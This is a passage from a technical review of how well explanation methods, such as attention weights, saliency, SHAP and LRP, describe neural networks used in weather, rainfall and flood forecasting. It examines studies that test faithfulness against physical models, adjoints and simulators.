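Each group of inputs has its own set of weights, so weights cannot be compared between groups. In the electricity data that Lim and colleagues used, the customer's identity was the only fixed attribute, and its weight was 1.000 in every case. An input that is alone in its group always has that weight, however little the network relies on it.

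A second set of weights covers time. An LSTM first passes through the combined vectors in order, and an attention layer then computes, for each future step, a weight for every earlier position. Ordinary transformers have several attention "heads", each with its own weights and its own version of the vectors (the "values") that the weights multiply. Averaging the weights over heads then mixes factors that apply to different quantities. In the Temporal Fusion Transformer, all H heads share one set of values V:

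output = [(1/H) Σₕ Aₕ] × V × (a final linear layer)

where Aₕ contains the weights of head h. The average weight for a day is therefore exactly the factor that multiplies that day's vector. However, the vector comes out of the LSTM, which carries a memory of earlier days, so a high weight on Tuesday may reflect Monday's rain. Another gated connection lets signals bypass the attention layer altogether.

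Lim and colleagues proposed using the weights to rank variables, find seasonal patterns and detect unusual periods. They ranked variables by median weight over the test data. When forecasting electricity use, the hour of the day ranked first among the past inputs (0.462), ahead of past electricity use (0.359), and the attention weights peaked at daily intervals. They concluded that the network picks out inputs that "intuitively play a significant role in predictions". But they did not remove the highly weighted inputs to test whether the forecasts depended on them.

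They did test the layer as a whole by replacing the softmax weights with learned constants and retraining, which raised the error of the 90th-percentile forecasts by about 4.1% on average. Letting the weights vary from case to case therefore improves the forecasts, but this doesn't establish that a predictor with a larger weight matters more.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

Suppose a network has two predictors, humidity and wind, and calls their processed values a and b. It gives them constant weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A second network makes the processed humidity four times as large and the processed wind four times as small, with the weights swapped:

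0.8a + 0.2b = 0.2 × (4a) + 0.8 × (b/4)

If a = 10 and b = 5, both sums are 8 + 1 = 9. The two networks make identical forecasts for any weather, so they fit any dataset equally well. But humidity would rank first in a chart of one network's weights, and wind would rank first in a chart of the other's. Permutation importance and interventional SHAP values depend only on the inputs and the forecasts, so they would be the same for both networks.

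The normalisation in step 2 does not prevent this. Standard layer normalisation brings every vector to a common scale, but then multiplies the result by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Training can quadruple both for humidity, divide both by four for wind, and shift the softmax scores to compensate.

The equivalence is exact only if the weights are constant. When they vary from day to day, a fixed shift in the scores preserves the ratio in which the two predictors enter the sum but changes the size of the sum. When the first network's weights are 0.78 and 0.22, the second network's are 0.18 and 0.82, and its sum is 7% too small. When the first network's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the second network's sum is 27% too small. Later layers can correct part of this error, so the two networks are approximately equivalent, but the approximation gets worse as the weights vary more.

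Among the inputs known in advance in Lim and colleagues' traffic data, the hour of the day had a weight of 0.781 at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A rescaled network could reproduce those forecasts almost perfectly with very different weights. In the stock-market data, the weight of the day of the month ranged from 0.069 at the 10th percentile to 0.913 at the 90th, so no fixed rescaling would closely reproduce the forecasts.

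Comparing the same weights on different days is therefore safer than comparing two predictors' average weights. If the ratio of humidity's weight to wind's weight doubles from one day to another in one network, it also doubles in the rescaled one. Published charts usually rank predictors by their average weights.

A large weight can also be misleading if the predictor's processed vector hardly changes with the weather, because it then adds little more than a constant. A predictor with a weight near zero can still have a strong effect, because the network that computes the weights takes every predictor as input. For instance, the time of year could have a weight of 0.01 and still determine whether humidity or wind gets most of the remaining weight.

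One partial remedy is to multiply each weight by the size of the vector it applies to. In the example above, this gives humidity 8 and wind 1 in both networks. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a method of this kind among several repairs proposed for attention weights. The multiplication removes the ambiguity of scale, but later layers can still amplify, cancel or discard their inputs.

### The dispute over attention

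Language researchers argued over the same question in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained LSTM networks with an attention layer on tasks such as judging film reviews, answering questions and recognising diabetes in hospital notes. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

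For the first test, Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlations were between 0.08 and 0.47. Correlations between the weights and the effect of deleting each word were similar (0.05 to 0.44). In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients was 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that the recurrent layer was responsible for the lower correlations, because each word's vector may already contain information about all the others. The Temporal Fusion Transformer has the same arrangement, with days in place of words.

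For the second test, they shuffled the attention weights within each text, which often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction nearly unchanged. In one negative film review, the highlighted word changed from "waste" to "was" under the alternative weights, and the network's score remained 0.01. Hospital notes from diabetic patients were an exception, because a few words revealed the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

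Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first experiment but disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, one text at a time, and left the rest of the network unchanged, without showing that a trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

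Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed checking first whether a network needs attention at all. When they fixed all attention weights to be equal, the F1 score on one set of news articles, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a network performs almost as well without learned attention weights, it is a poor test of whether those weights explain its predictions. They then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, although the weights could not move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had.

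Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processed each word without its context. Its F1 scores on two of the tasks were:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes notes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| taken from the imitating network | 0.503 | 0.700 |

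The original weights were the most useful, so they were not arbitrary. But this test shows only an association between the weights and words that are informative about the answer, not how much the LSTM used those words. The imitating networks are more relevant to use, and they support Jain and Wallace's claim that nearly the same predictions can come with substantially different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention.

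Later work has not settled the matter. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested whether attention-based explanations helped people understand a model and concluded that they did not. Even a faithful explanation could fail this test, because it measures usefulness. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the 2019 debate relied mainly on experiments, and cites later work arguing that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the language task.

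*Order in the Court* also cites a more basic question from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry whether attention is faithful when saliency methods already exist. One reason, which Lim and colleagues had given for time series, is that the usual forms of SHAP and similar methods ignore the order of the inputs and treat neighbouring time steps separately. This criticism is fair, but it does not make attention weights more faithful, and grouping neighbouring days before calculating SHAP values would partly address it.

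### Attention on mostly dry records

Rainfall records pose a further difficulty because attention can become nearly uniform when a series consists mostly of zeros, as Gao, Chen and colleagues showed in *Deep Extreme Transformer* (2026). An attention weight is the softmax of a similarity score between two positions in the series. If most positions contain zeros, the scores are almost equal, and each of T days gets a weight close to 1/T, or about 0.01 for the 96-day inputs that Gao and colleagues used. Their attention maps became visibly flatter as the share of zeros increased.

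The theorem's proof assumes that the input vectors are mostly zero or close to it. In the South Australian data, 80% of the rainfall values were zero, but the inputs also included temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, which vary on dry days. The theorem therefore applies most directly to networks that forecast rain from past rain alone.

Days can contribute unequally to an attention layer's output even when the attention map is flat. With equal weights, the output is the average of the days' value vectors, so one stormy day with a large vector could dominate it. A forecaster couldn't tell from the map which day that was.

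As a remedy, Gao and colleagues multiply the similarity score by 1 for days with rain and by 0.25 for dry days. On a chronological split, their full network had a mean squared error of 0.512 for 24-day forecasts, compared with 0.652 for the best competing network. Going back to standard attention raised the error of their 96-day forecasts from 0.532 to 0.640. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the new weights explain the forecasts.

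The remedy makes the weights harder to interpret, because a high weight on a wet day now partly results from a fixed rule. The rule can also favour dry days when scores are negative. If a wet day and a dry day both have a score of −2, the wet day's score stays at −2 while the dry day's becomes −0.5, so the dry day gets about 4.5 times as much weight.

### River runoff and cyclone rainfall

Rasiya Koya and Roy (2025), in *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation*, used the Temporal Fusion Transformer to simulate daily river flow from weather data, so rain was an input, not the target. They trained a single design on 1999–2008 data from 531 US river basins and tested it on data from 1989–1999. They repeated the training from ten random starting points and averaged the outputs. The median skill relative to always predicting the average flow was 0.821, compared with 0.820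 for an LSTM.

The weather inputs came from three datasets (Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS), each with its own version of precipitation, solar radiation, temperature and vapour pressure. Precipitation had the largest weights, followed by solar radiation. Rasiya Koya and Roy took this as confirmation that the network had learned known hydrology. Daymet's precipitation had a higher weight than the other two versions, so they suggested it may be more reliable.

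The first conclusion is plausible, but the weights add little evidence for it. The network's accuracy was already good evidence, since it could hardly reach a skill of 0.82 without using rain. The weights are not enough to support the second conclusion. The three datasets describe the same rain, so the network can draw on any of them, and the rescaling problem applies to each. Training on one dataset at a time and comparing the errors would test their quality more directly. Rasiya Koya and Roy did not check the weights by removing inputs or report how much the weights varied among the ten networks.

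In their earlier study, *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Streamflow Prediction*, Rasiya Koya and Roy (2023) trained a separate network for each of 2,610 basins and published the weights for one North American basin. Past river flow had the largest weight among the changing inputs, followed by precipitation. Among the 211 fixed attributes, the basin's average potential evaporation in November had the largest weight. The weights did not explain why it mattered there, and they suggested investigating this.

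But this network was trained on a single basin, so the November value was the same in every training case. The network could not have learned how river flow depends on that value and could only use it as a constant, which any other fixed attribute could have supplied just as well. The ranking of these attributes therefore contains no information about the basin's hydrology, even though a role for evaporation seems plausible.

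*An Explainable Deep Learning Method With Squeeze and Excitation Block* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of attention in forecasting six-hour rain that falls far from a tropical cyclone but is fed by moisture the cyclone transports. Its convolutional network combines reanalysis fields, features of the moisture transport, recent satellite rainfall and a terrain map, and represents each of these four data types with 64 internal maps, or channels. An attention block averages each channel over the region and uses the 256 averages to compute a gate between 0 and 1 for every channel.

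The "attention" they report is not the size of these gates. If Gᵢ is the gate for channel i and xⱼ is the average of channel j, they calculated

cⱼ = Σᵢ ∂Gᵢ/∂xⱼ

and defined the attention to terrain as the sum of cⱼ² over the terrain channels, divided by the sum over all channels. This measures how sensitive the gates are to the terrain channels. It does not measure how much the rain forecast depends on terrain.

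Xiao and colleagues then gave the moisture-transport branch new activation functions based on earlier findings about cyclone rain, and changed the training objective to emphasise heavy rain and places that cyclone moisture often reaches. During a storm in Henan, China, in July 2021, the two changes together raised the attention to terrain by 21.74% (percentage points, judging by the reported shares). In the 2021–2023 averages, which give context for this result, the heavy-rain score is the number of correct forecasts of at least 25 mm divided by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms.

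| Version of the network | Attention to terrain | Heavy-rain score |
|---|---|---|
| no attention block | – | 0.246 |
| attention block added | about 1% | 0.206 |
| new activation functions | 14.4% | 0.201 |
| new training objective as well | 20.4% | 0.236 |

The new activation functions increased the attention to terrain more than tenfold, while the heavy-rain score fell slightly. The final version was still a little worse than the network without an attention block. It did better in the Henan storm (0.44 compared with 0.30), but that is a single event. Xiao and colleagues also tested terrain more directly by adding it to a network that had only reanalysis and satellite rainfall, which improved the scores for lighter rain but lowered the heavy-rain score from 0.171 to 0.126.

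The attention share may have risen partly because the scale of the channels changed. Halving the values in a channel and doubling the weights that follow leaves every gate unchanged but multiplies cⱼ² by four. The new activation functions limit the moisture channels to values between 0 and 1, so they could have changed the shares in this way. The terrain map is also the same for every forecast. If the terrain channels contain only terrain, as the calculation assumes, their averages never change, and the measure describes how the gates would respond to a change that never occurs. Flattening the mountains in the input and recording the change in forecast rain would test the network's use of terrain more directly.

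### Readable models and readable parts

In *Please stop explaining black box models for high stakes decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for avoiding such problems by building models that people can read. As Wiegreffe and Pinter summarise her position, an explanation is a plausible but not necessarily faithful reconstruction of how a model reached its decision. Interpretability is harder to achieve but more desirable, because it shows people overall how inputs relate to outputs, as the coefficients of a linear regression do.

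In a regression, a coefficient of 0.5 mm of rain per percentage point of humidity multiplies a measured quantity in known units, and the result is added directly to the forecast. A variable-selection weight multiplies a learned quantity with no fixed scale, and the result goes through many more calculations before it affects the forecast. The regression coefficient can still mislead us about the atmosphere if humidity is a proxy for something else, but it is clear how the model uses humidity.

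In *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms*, Kitada (2023) raises the usual objection that models designed to be transparent typically have limited predictive performance. For example, if rain depends on moisture multiplied by uplift, a model that adds a separate term for each will miss the interaction unless someone includes it.

How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up depends on the task, though. Climatology, which anyone can understand, was almost as good as the best trained model at classifying months in Bangladesh. In tests by Lim and colleagues, the Temporal Fusion Transformer's median forecasts had 7% lower error on average than the next best method. Only part of that network is interpretable, so the result is little evidence of how accurate a fully interpretable model would be, although it is sometimes cited as proof that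 interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy.

O'Loughlin and colleagues, who distinguish statistical from component-level understanding, have a less demanding aim than Rudin. They want neural networks to have parts that help researchers diagnose errors, as physical climate models do. Nobody can follow a climate model in full, but researchers can sometimes trace an error to one part of it, such as the formula for a process too small for the grid to resolve.

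An unusual weight is weak evidence that the layer producing it caused a bad forecast, because the layer's scale is arbitrary and other layers can compensate for what it does. Experiments that replace or add a component are more informative. Lim and colleagues' 4.1% increase in error, and the drop in heavy-rain score when Xiao and colleagues added their attention block, both link a change in performance to a specific component. But these experiments involve retraining, which lets the rest of the network adapt, so they measure what a component adds to a design. Finding out how one fitted network uses a component requires changing that component while keeping everything else fixed.

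## Tests against known equations and physical models

An explanation may misdescribe the network, or the network may have learned something false about the atmosphere, and researchers need different tests for these two errors. They can test faithfulness, which is how well an explanation describes what the fitted model does, by changing the network or its inputs. To test physical agreement, which is how well an explanation matches a reference derived from equations or a physical model, they need a system whose behaviour they can work out without the network.

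### Tests that need no physics

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test of faithfulness that replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, computes the explanation again and compares it with the original. The randomised network has no forecasting ability, so an explanation of what the network learned should change a great deal. If the map stays much the same, its pattern comes from the input or the network's architecture rather than from training.

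Input×Gradient gives a score of zero to any input of zero, so on a raw radar image it can only highlight pixels where it is raining. This is true for any weights, so the map for a randomised network would still show the outline of the storm. A forecaster might take this map as evidence that the network had learned to recognise storms.

Bommer and colleagues included this check in a broader comparison of explanation methods. They trained two networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, to recognise the decade from a map of a year's average temperatures. The maps came from 40 climate simulations covering 1920–2080. They then scored each method on five properties:

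- Robustness: the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly.
- Faithfulness: altering the inputs with high scores changes the output more than altering the others.
- Randomisation: the explanation changes when the weights are randomised.
- Complexity: the explanation concentrates on a few inputs, which counts as better.
- Localisation: the high scores fall in a region where the researchers expect them.

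Each score measured skill relative to an explanation made of random numbers. Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Input×Gradient did well on robustness, faithfulness and complexity but less well on randomisation. The plain gradient, and three variants that average it over noisy copies of the input, the weights or both, were about as robust but did better on randomisation and worse on faithfulness and complexity. Based on the radar example, one reason for this trade-off may be that multiplying by the input copies the input's pattern into the map.

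Some of the results differed between the two networks, so Bommer and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation for each research task. That seems sensible, but a higher score may not always be better. Higgs and colleagues point out that an explanation ought to change abruptly near a physical threshold. If the air is just short of the conditions for a thunderstorm, slightly more warmth may produce one, and an explanation that hardly changed would miss this. The faithfulness score has the same problem with artificial weather as shuffling and occlusion. None of the five properties measures agreement with physics, although localisation comes close when the expected region has a physical justification.

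### A benchmark with known contributions

Mamalakis and colleagues took a different approach in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*. They generated artificial data from a formula in which every input has its own separate term:

y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C_d(x_d)

No term combines two inputs, so Cᵢ(xᵢ) is the contribution of input i. Researchers can train a network on such data and compare its explanations with the true contributions.

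For example, suppose rain increases by 0.5 mm for every percentage point of humidity above 70%, and by 1 mm for every metre per second of onshore wind. With 90% humidity and a wind of 4 m/s, humidity contributes 10 mm and wind 4 mm. A perfect attribution would therefore rank humidity first, but a perfect saliency map would rank wind first because it gives the rates of increase, 0.5 and 1. A saliency map can thus differ from the true contributions and still describe the network correctly.

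The separate terms make the benchmark easy to interpret but leave out interactions, such as moisture multiplied by uplift. Attribution methods are most likely to disagree when there are interactions, since Integrated Gradients and SHAP are only guaranteed to give the same result for additive models.

A second limitation is that the known contributions are those of the formula, which may differ from the network's. When inputs are correlated, a network can rely on them in different proportions from the formula and still predict well, but a faithful explanation of that network would get a low score. Bommer and colleagues make a related point about benchmarks in general, that an exact reference would require either perfect knowledge of how the network handles its inputs or a network specially built for the purpose.

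### The Lorenz-63 experiment

Higgs and colleagues used a system that has interactions and changes over time, but whose equations are still known exactly. Edward Lorenz published it in 1963 as a drastic simplification of convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below. It has three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The path of (x, y, z) loops around one of two lobes and crosses to the other at irregular times. Within a lobe, a small change in the starting point usually makes little difference to a short forecast, but near the crossing it can determine which lobe the system enters next.

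Their network had three hidden layers. It used the current values of x, y and z to forecast their values 0.25 time units ahead, which is 25 steps of the numerical solution. They trained it on the first 64% of a 200,000-step simulation, validated it on the next 16% and tested it on the rest. Its R² on the test data was 0.9999, so it accounted for 99.99% of the variation. They computed the explanations on a separate simulation.

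Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could calculate how each future variable responds to each present one without using the network. Meteorologists call the resulting table of derivatives, T, the tangent linear model. In the second equation, for example, the derivative of y's rate of change with respect to x is 28 − z, which is +8 when z is 20 and −7 when z is 35. Following such responses through all 25 steps gives T. Higgs and colleagues then produced three references by substituting T for the network's gradient in the formulas of the explanation methods.

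| Reference | Calculation for input i | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
| plain | T | saliency |
| state-weighted | xᵢ × T | Input×Gradient, LRP |
| path-integrated | (xᵢ − baseline value) × average of T along the path from the baseline | Integrated Gradients, SHAP |

The score magnitudes correlated at 0.86–0.99 with the matching reference and only 0.19–0.33 with a mismatched one. The exception was LRP with the α1β0 rule, which ignores negative contributions. Its signed scores correlated at 0.68 with Input×Gradient, compared with 0.95 for the other two LRP rules.

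A high correlation here is strong evidence because it occurs only if the network has learned the dynamics and the method describes the network correctly. The low correlations with mismatched references do not indicate errors, since the methods measure different things. If the saliency and SHAP rankings in a rainfall paper differ, both may be right.

Higgs and colleagues also found that agreement in sign is a weak test. Scores had the same sign as a mismatched reference 65–76% of the time, compared with 90–100% for the matching one. But discarding the signs made the methods harder to tell apart. Signed saliency scores were almost uncorrelated with Input×Gradient and LRP scores (−0.08 to 0.02), while correlations between absolute values reached 0.35.

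### Poor agreement where forecasts are good

The network's explanations agreed least with the physical references in the stable lobes, where its forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues compared the pattern of scores at each of 500 states with the matching reference, ignoring overall size. They also calculated the ratio of the greatest to the least stretching that the system applies to small differences at each state. As this ratio rose, the mismatch fell for six of the seven methods (rank correlations from −0.46 to −0.80), while the forecast error rose slightly (0.23).

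This is probably because training penalises forecast errors, and wrong sensitivities cause only small errors where the system is stable. Suppose the forecast should respond by 0.2 to one input and by 0.1 to another, and the network has these the wrong way round. A one-unit change in the first input then causes an error of 0.1. If both responses were fifty times larger, the same mistake would cause an error of 5 and a squared error 2,500 times as large, so training would be much more likely to correct it. The measure of agreement is the same in both cases because it ignores the size of the responses.

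Part of the result may come from the measure itself. Where the system stretches differences mainly in one direction, that direction dominates the comparison, so a network can score well by reproducing that direction accurately even if it has large errors in the others.

Something similar could apply to rain. During a settled dry spell, a network could have many different sensitivities to humidity and wind and still correctly forecast no rain. Good forecasts on dry days, which make up most rainfall records, would be little evidence that the network had learned how rain responds to those predictors. Higgs and colleagues say nobody has tested whether operational models show this gap, and they describe the Lorenz system as a best case for explanation methods.

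Two other studies warn against inferring correct sensitivities from accurate forecasts. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) compares networks' sensitivities with the exact physical ones for two-dimensional convection, the system that Lorenz simplified, and calls for checking the gradients before relying on them. *On the Importance of the Jacobian of a DNN Observation Operator* concerns networks that help combine land observations with a physical model. It finds that accurate predictions did not guarantee accurate sensitivities, and warns that errors and redundant variables in the inputs can distort what a network learns.

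### Weather networks and physical adjoints

A full weather model has too many variables to store every derivative, so meteorologists use an adjoint model. It starts from one forecast quantity, such as the rain over a river basin in two days, and traces its gradient back through the model's equations to every variable in the starting state. This adjoint sensitivity has the same definition as saliency, so researchers can directly compare a map computed from physical equations with one computed from a trained network.

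Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, made this comparison for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in 2010. They used SFNO, a successor to FourCastNet, to forecast the average kinetic energy of the low-level wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead, in six steps of six hours. The reference came from an earlier study that used the adjoint of COAMPS, a regional physical model.

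The network and the physical model gave very similar sensitivity maps. In both, wind strength depended most on a filament of moist air about 40 km wide, stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. Adding moisture inside the filament and removing it on either side would have strengthened the storm. The network also reproduced an S-shaped pattern in the sensitivity to the north–south wind. Its maps were blurrier than the physical model's and had lower peaks.

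Baño-Medina and colleagues then tested whether the gradients described the network's response to realistic changes. They scaled the sensitivity pattern to the size of typical measurement errors, at most about 1 m/s for wind and 1°C for temperature, and added it to the starting state. The forecast kinetic energy in the bay rose by up to 70 m²/s². Subtracting the pattern lowered the energy by a similar amount, while adding the pattern 20 degrees further west had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the gradients faithfully described the network's behaviour for this storm.

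The physical agreement was less complete than the maps suggest. The network also responded to conditions high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues knew of no physical reason for this. It depended heavily on geopotential, which is roughly the height at which the air reaches a given pressure. COAMPS calculates geopotential from its other variables, so the sensitivity to geopotential could not be separated out in that model. This difference may therefore reflect how the network spreads its dependence across overlapping inputs more than a physical error. When the researchers altered the starting state, surface pressure also changed less in the network than in the physical model.

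They call the comparison "purely qualitative" because the two models had different starting data, resolutions and humidity variables. Xynthia was also in the network's training data, though it made up only 0.01% of the samples.

Doyle and Lloveras (2026), in *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, report a correlation of at least 0.7 between neural and physical sensitivities over more than 100 cases. This makes it less likely that Xynthia was a lucky choice, but a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in one map unexplained by the other. For the storm that flooded parts of California in February 2019, they also show maps from GraphCast and the COAMPS adjoint side by side. These maps show the sensitivity of 48-hour precipitation to water vapour about 3 km above the ground.

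Doyle and Lloveras then use GraphCast's gradients for five-day forecasts and consider them valid beyond ten days, which they say is not possible with physical adjoints. With no physical adjoint to check the network against at those lead times, they rely on indirect evidence, such as sensitivity patterns that tilt with height as they do in physical models.

Higgs and colleagues describe a study that used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting state, which reduced ten-day forecast errors by 86%. They see this as a way to find errors in the reanalysis. The result shows that the gradients are useful, but the adjustments could also be compensating for errors in GraphCast.

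### Different results for GraphCast

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*. They studied GraphCast and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves equations for the motion of the air and uses neural networks for smaller-scale processes such as cloud formation. They first checked their calculation of GraphCast's derivatives by computing the same quantity in two ways. The results agreed to 15 digits, so any unrealistic sensitivity came from the network rather than a numerical mistake.

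They then compared the two with MPAS-A, a physical model. In one test, they changed the west–east wind at a single point in the core of a jet stream, about 10 km up, and followed the effect for six hours. The effect moved downstream in both GraphCast and MPAS-A, but in GraphCast a strong effect also remained at the original point. A jet of 50 m/s would carry air more than 1,000 km in six hours, so the effect that remained has no obvious physical cause.

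In the second test, Tian and colleagues traced the temperature at that point back to conditions six hours earlier. MPAS-A was sensitive to temperatures upstream, but GraphCast was sensitive only to the temperature at the point itself. GraphCast's sensitivity to humidity extended upstream, but was about ten times as strong as in MPAS-A. NeuralGCM's upstream patterns were more realistic, but had noise at various heights, which they attribute to the model's neural components.

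The two adjoint studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Baño-Medina and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | SFNO | GraphCast and NeuralGCM |
| Forecast quantity | average wind energy over a bay | temperature at one point |
| Lead time | 36 hours | 6 hours |
| Weather | a rapidly strengthening storm | a jet stream |
| Physical adjoint | includes clouds and convection | covers only motions the grid can resolve |

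The last row matters most for the humidity result. Moisture strengthens a storm mainly through the heat released when vapour condenses. The MPAS-A adjoint leaves out convection and other processes too small for its grid, so it probably underestimates the effect of humidity, and this error may account for some of the tenfold difference. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because GraphCast's strongest humidity sensitivities were mainly above the level of the jet, where the air contains very little vapour to condense. Tian and colleagues also chose some of their cases to limit the influence of the missing processes.

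The gradients are also less noisy when the forecast quantity is an average over a bay rather than the value at a single point, because averaging cancels some of the noise. A change in the wind at one isolated point is unlike any weather in the training data. The effect that stayed in place may come from GraphCast's design. The network computes a change and adds it to the current state, so an isolated disturbance stays where it is unless the learned part of the network cancels it.

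The Lorenz results suggest another reason, since agreement there was better when the system strongly amplified differences in one direction. A storm intensifying over 36 hours resembles that situation more than a jet stream over six hours does. GraphCast did poorly in the six-hour test, but Doyle and Lloveras present its 48-hour rain map as an example of agreement, so the choice of test probably explains some of the conflict. Running both tests on the same network with the same adjoint would show how much. Until then, a saliency map for rain averaged over a region and at least a day seems safer to interpret than one for a single pixel a few hours ahead.

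### A faithfulness test on the Aurora model

Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, examined a large weather network without a physical reference. They applied LRP to the small version of Aurora for the Great Storm of 1987, starting from the network's internal representation of Europe. The scores for temperature, wind and pressure concentrated around the centre of the storm and its fronts. They then masked the 1% of pixels with the highest scores across the North Atlantic and measured how much the pressure forecast for Europe changed.

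When Kasteleyn and Lucic masked the areas that LRP highlighted, the squared change in Aurora's forecast was 3.31 times as large as when they masked random pixels, which makes the typical change about 1.8 times as large. This supports the claim that Aurora uses the highlighted areas. But random pixels are an easy comparison, because masking the core of a storm removes a connected feature, which anyone would expect to affect the forecast. A harder test would compare LRP's areas with the places that have the lowest pressure or strongest winds, to see whether LRP adds anything to a weather map. Kasteleyn and Lucic acknowledge that they studied only one storm and a small model.

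They also interpret the scores physically. LRP linked surface winds to internal features representing the air at about 150 hPa, some 13 km up, and they suggest that Aurora has learned how the surface and upper atmosphere are connected. Baño-Medina and colleagues found a link between upper levels and low-level winds in SFNO but suspected it was spurious. The two calculations differ, so both interpretations could be right. But experts can often find either a physical explanation for a pattern or a reason to doubt it, and masking pixels doesn't help decide between them. Only a comparison with a physical model could show whether the real atmosphere has a link of that strength.

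### Flood forecasts and a drainage simulator

In *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness, physical agreement and the effects of architecture separately. Their networks took rain as an input and forecast water levels. They trained four designs on data from 600 simulated storms in a coastal drainage network with 209 measuring points and a single outlet to the sea. The designs were a graph network, a hybrid with a physics component, and two models that track the water balance, one with a learned correction.

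The simulator made it possible to repeat the same storm with one difference. For each of 150 test storms, Zheng and colleagues ran it again with, for example, an extra 25.4 mm of rain or a higher sea level at the outlet. They gave each network the same history and the same change, then divided the network's change in peak water level by the simulator's. A ratio of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no response. The median ratios were:

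| Change | Graph network | Hybrid | Water balance with correction | Water balance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.4 mm more rain | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| sea level at the outlet 30 cm higher | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| gate, weir or pump held open or closed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All four network designs learned most of the response to rain, but none learned how high water at the outlet backs up through the drains. A faithful explanation of these networks can therefore be physically wrong. Zheng and colleagues calculated exact Shapley values for rain, storm surge and tide, and the values for surge were hardly more accurate than assuming no response. They correctly describe the networks, which barely respond to surge, but a planner who applied them to the drainage system would conclude that surge hardly matters.

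One possible cause of the failure is that information in a graph network travels only one connection per layer, so the effect of the sea cannot reach distant points. This limit does not explain the failure of the water-balance models, which could reach almost every affected point but still responded only next to the outlet. The test was also demanding, because in most storms the 30 cm rise was larger than 99% of the surges in training. But the networks also failed to respond to the gate, weir and pump, which Zheng and colleagues had varied at random during training. In a second simulated drainage network, the same model designs learned more than half of the response to valves, so the problem is not common to all drainage systems.

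Designs with similar forecast accuracy responded differently to added rain. With the actual rain and sea levels as inputs, the graph network and the hybrid were within 0.01 of each other in skill, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when Zheng and colleagues added rain, the graph network wrongly predicted a lower peak in about one in five cases where the simulator's peak rose, ten times as often as the hybrid did.

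To measure the effect of architecture alone, they repeated the tests with untrained copies of each network. Trained networks ranked locations by the impact of rain at least twice as well as the untrained copies, so training had contributed. But at real tidal stations around Miami, untrained copies with a physics component attributed about as much to surge as the trained versions did. A plausible map of surge effects from such a network could therefore come from its built-in equations, and would not show that the network had learned anything from the data.

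Real floods happen only once, so Zheng and colleagues also tried a check that needs only observations. It replaces the forecast rain or surge with the values that occurred and tests whether the predicted peak moves towards the observed one. They then tried the check on the simulator, where they knew the right answers. One version accepted every network that they had deliberately given only half the change in the inputs, and even one hybrid whose changes they had reversed. A stricter version accepted the graph network despite its errors with added rain, but rejected both water-balance models, which matched the size of the true response more closely. They therefore classed explanations of the drivers as "not checkable" for the six real regions in their study.

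### What a physical reference can establish about causes

The paired flood simulations intervene directly in a physical model, and an adjoint does so for very small changes, so both support causal claims about the simulated system. If a network responds the same way, its use of the input matches a causal relationship in the physical model, though not necessarily one in the atmosphere. The evidence is fairly strong for the moisture that fed Xynthia, because the network and the physical model agree and many earlier studies identified moisture as a driver of cyclones.

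The evidence is usually weaker for rain itself. Rain often comes from clouds too small for a model's grid, so physical models estimate their effects with approximate formulas. An adjoint is also accurate only while small changes have proportional effects. This usually stops being true after a few days, and can stop much sooner when a change starts or stops the rain. Where the air is far from the conditions for rain, a physical model and a good network both have a derivative of zero, so their agreement doesn't show why it is dry.

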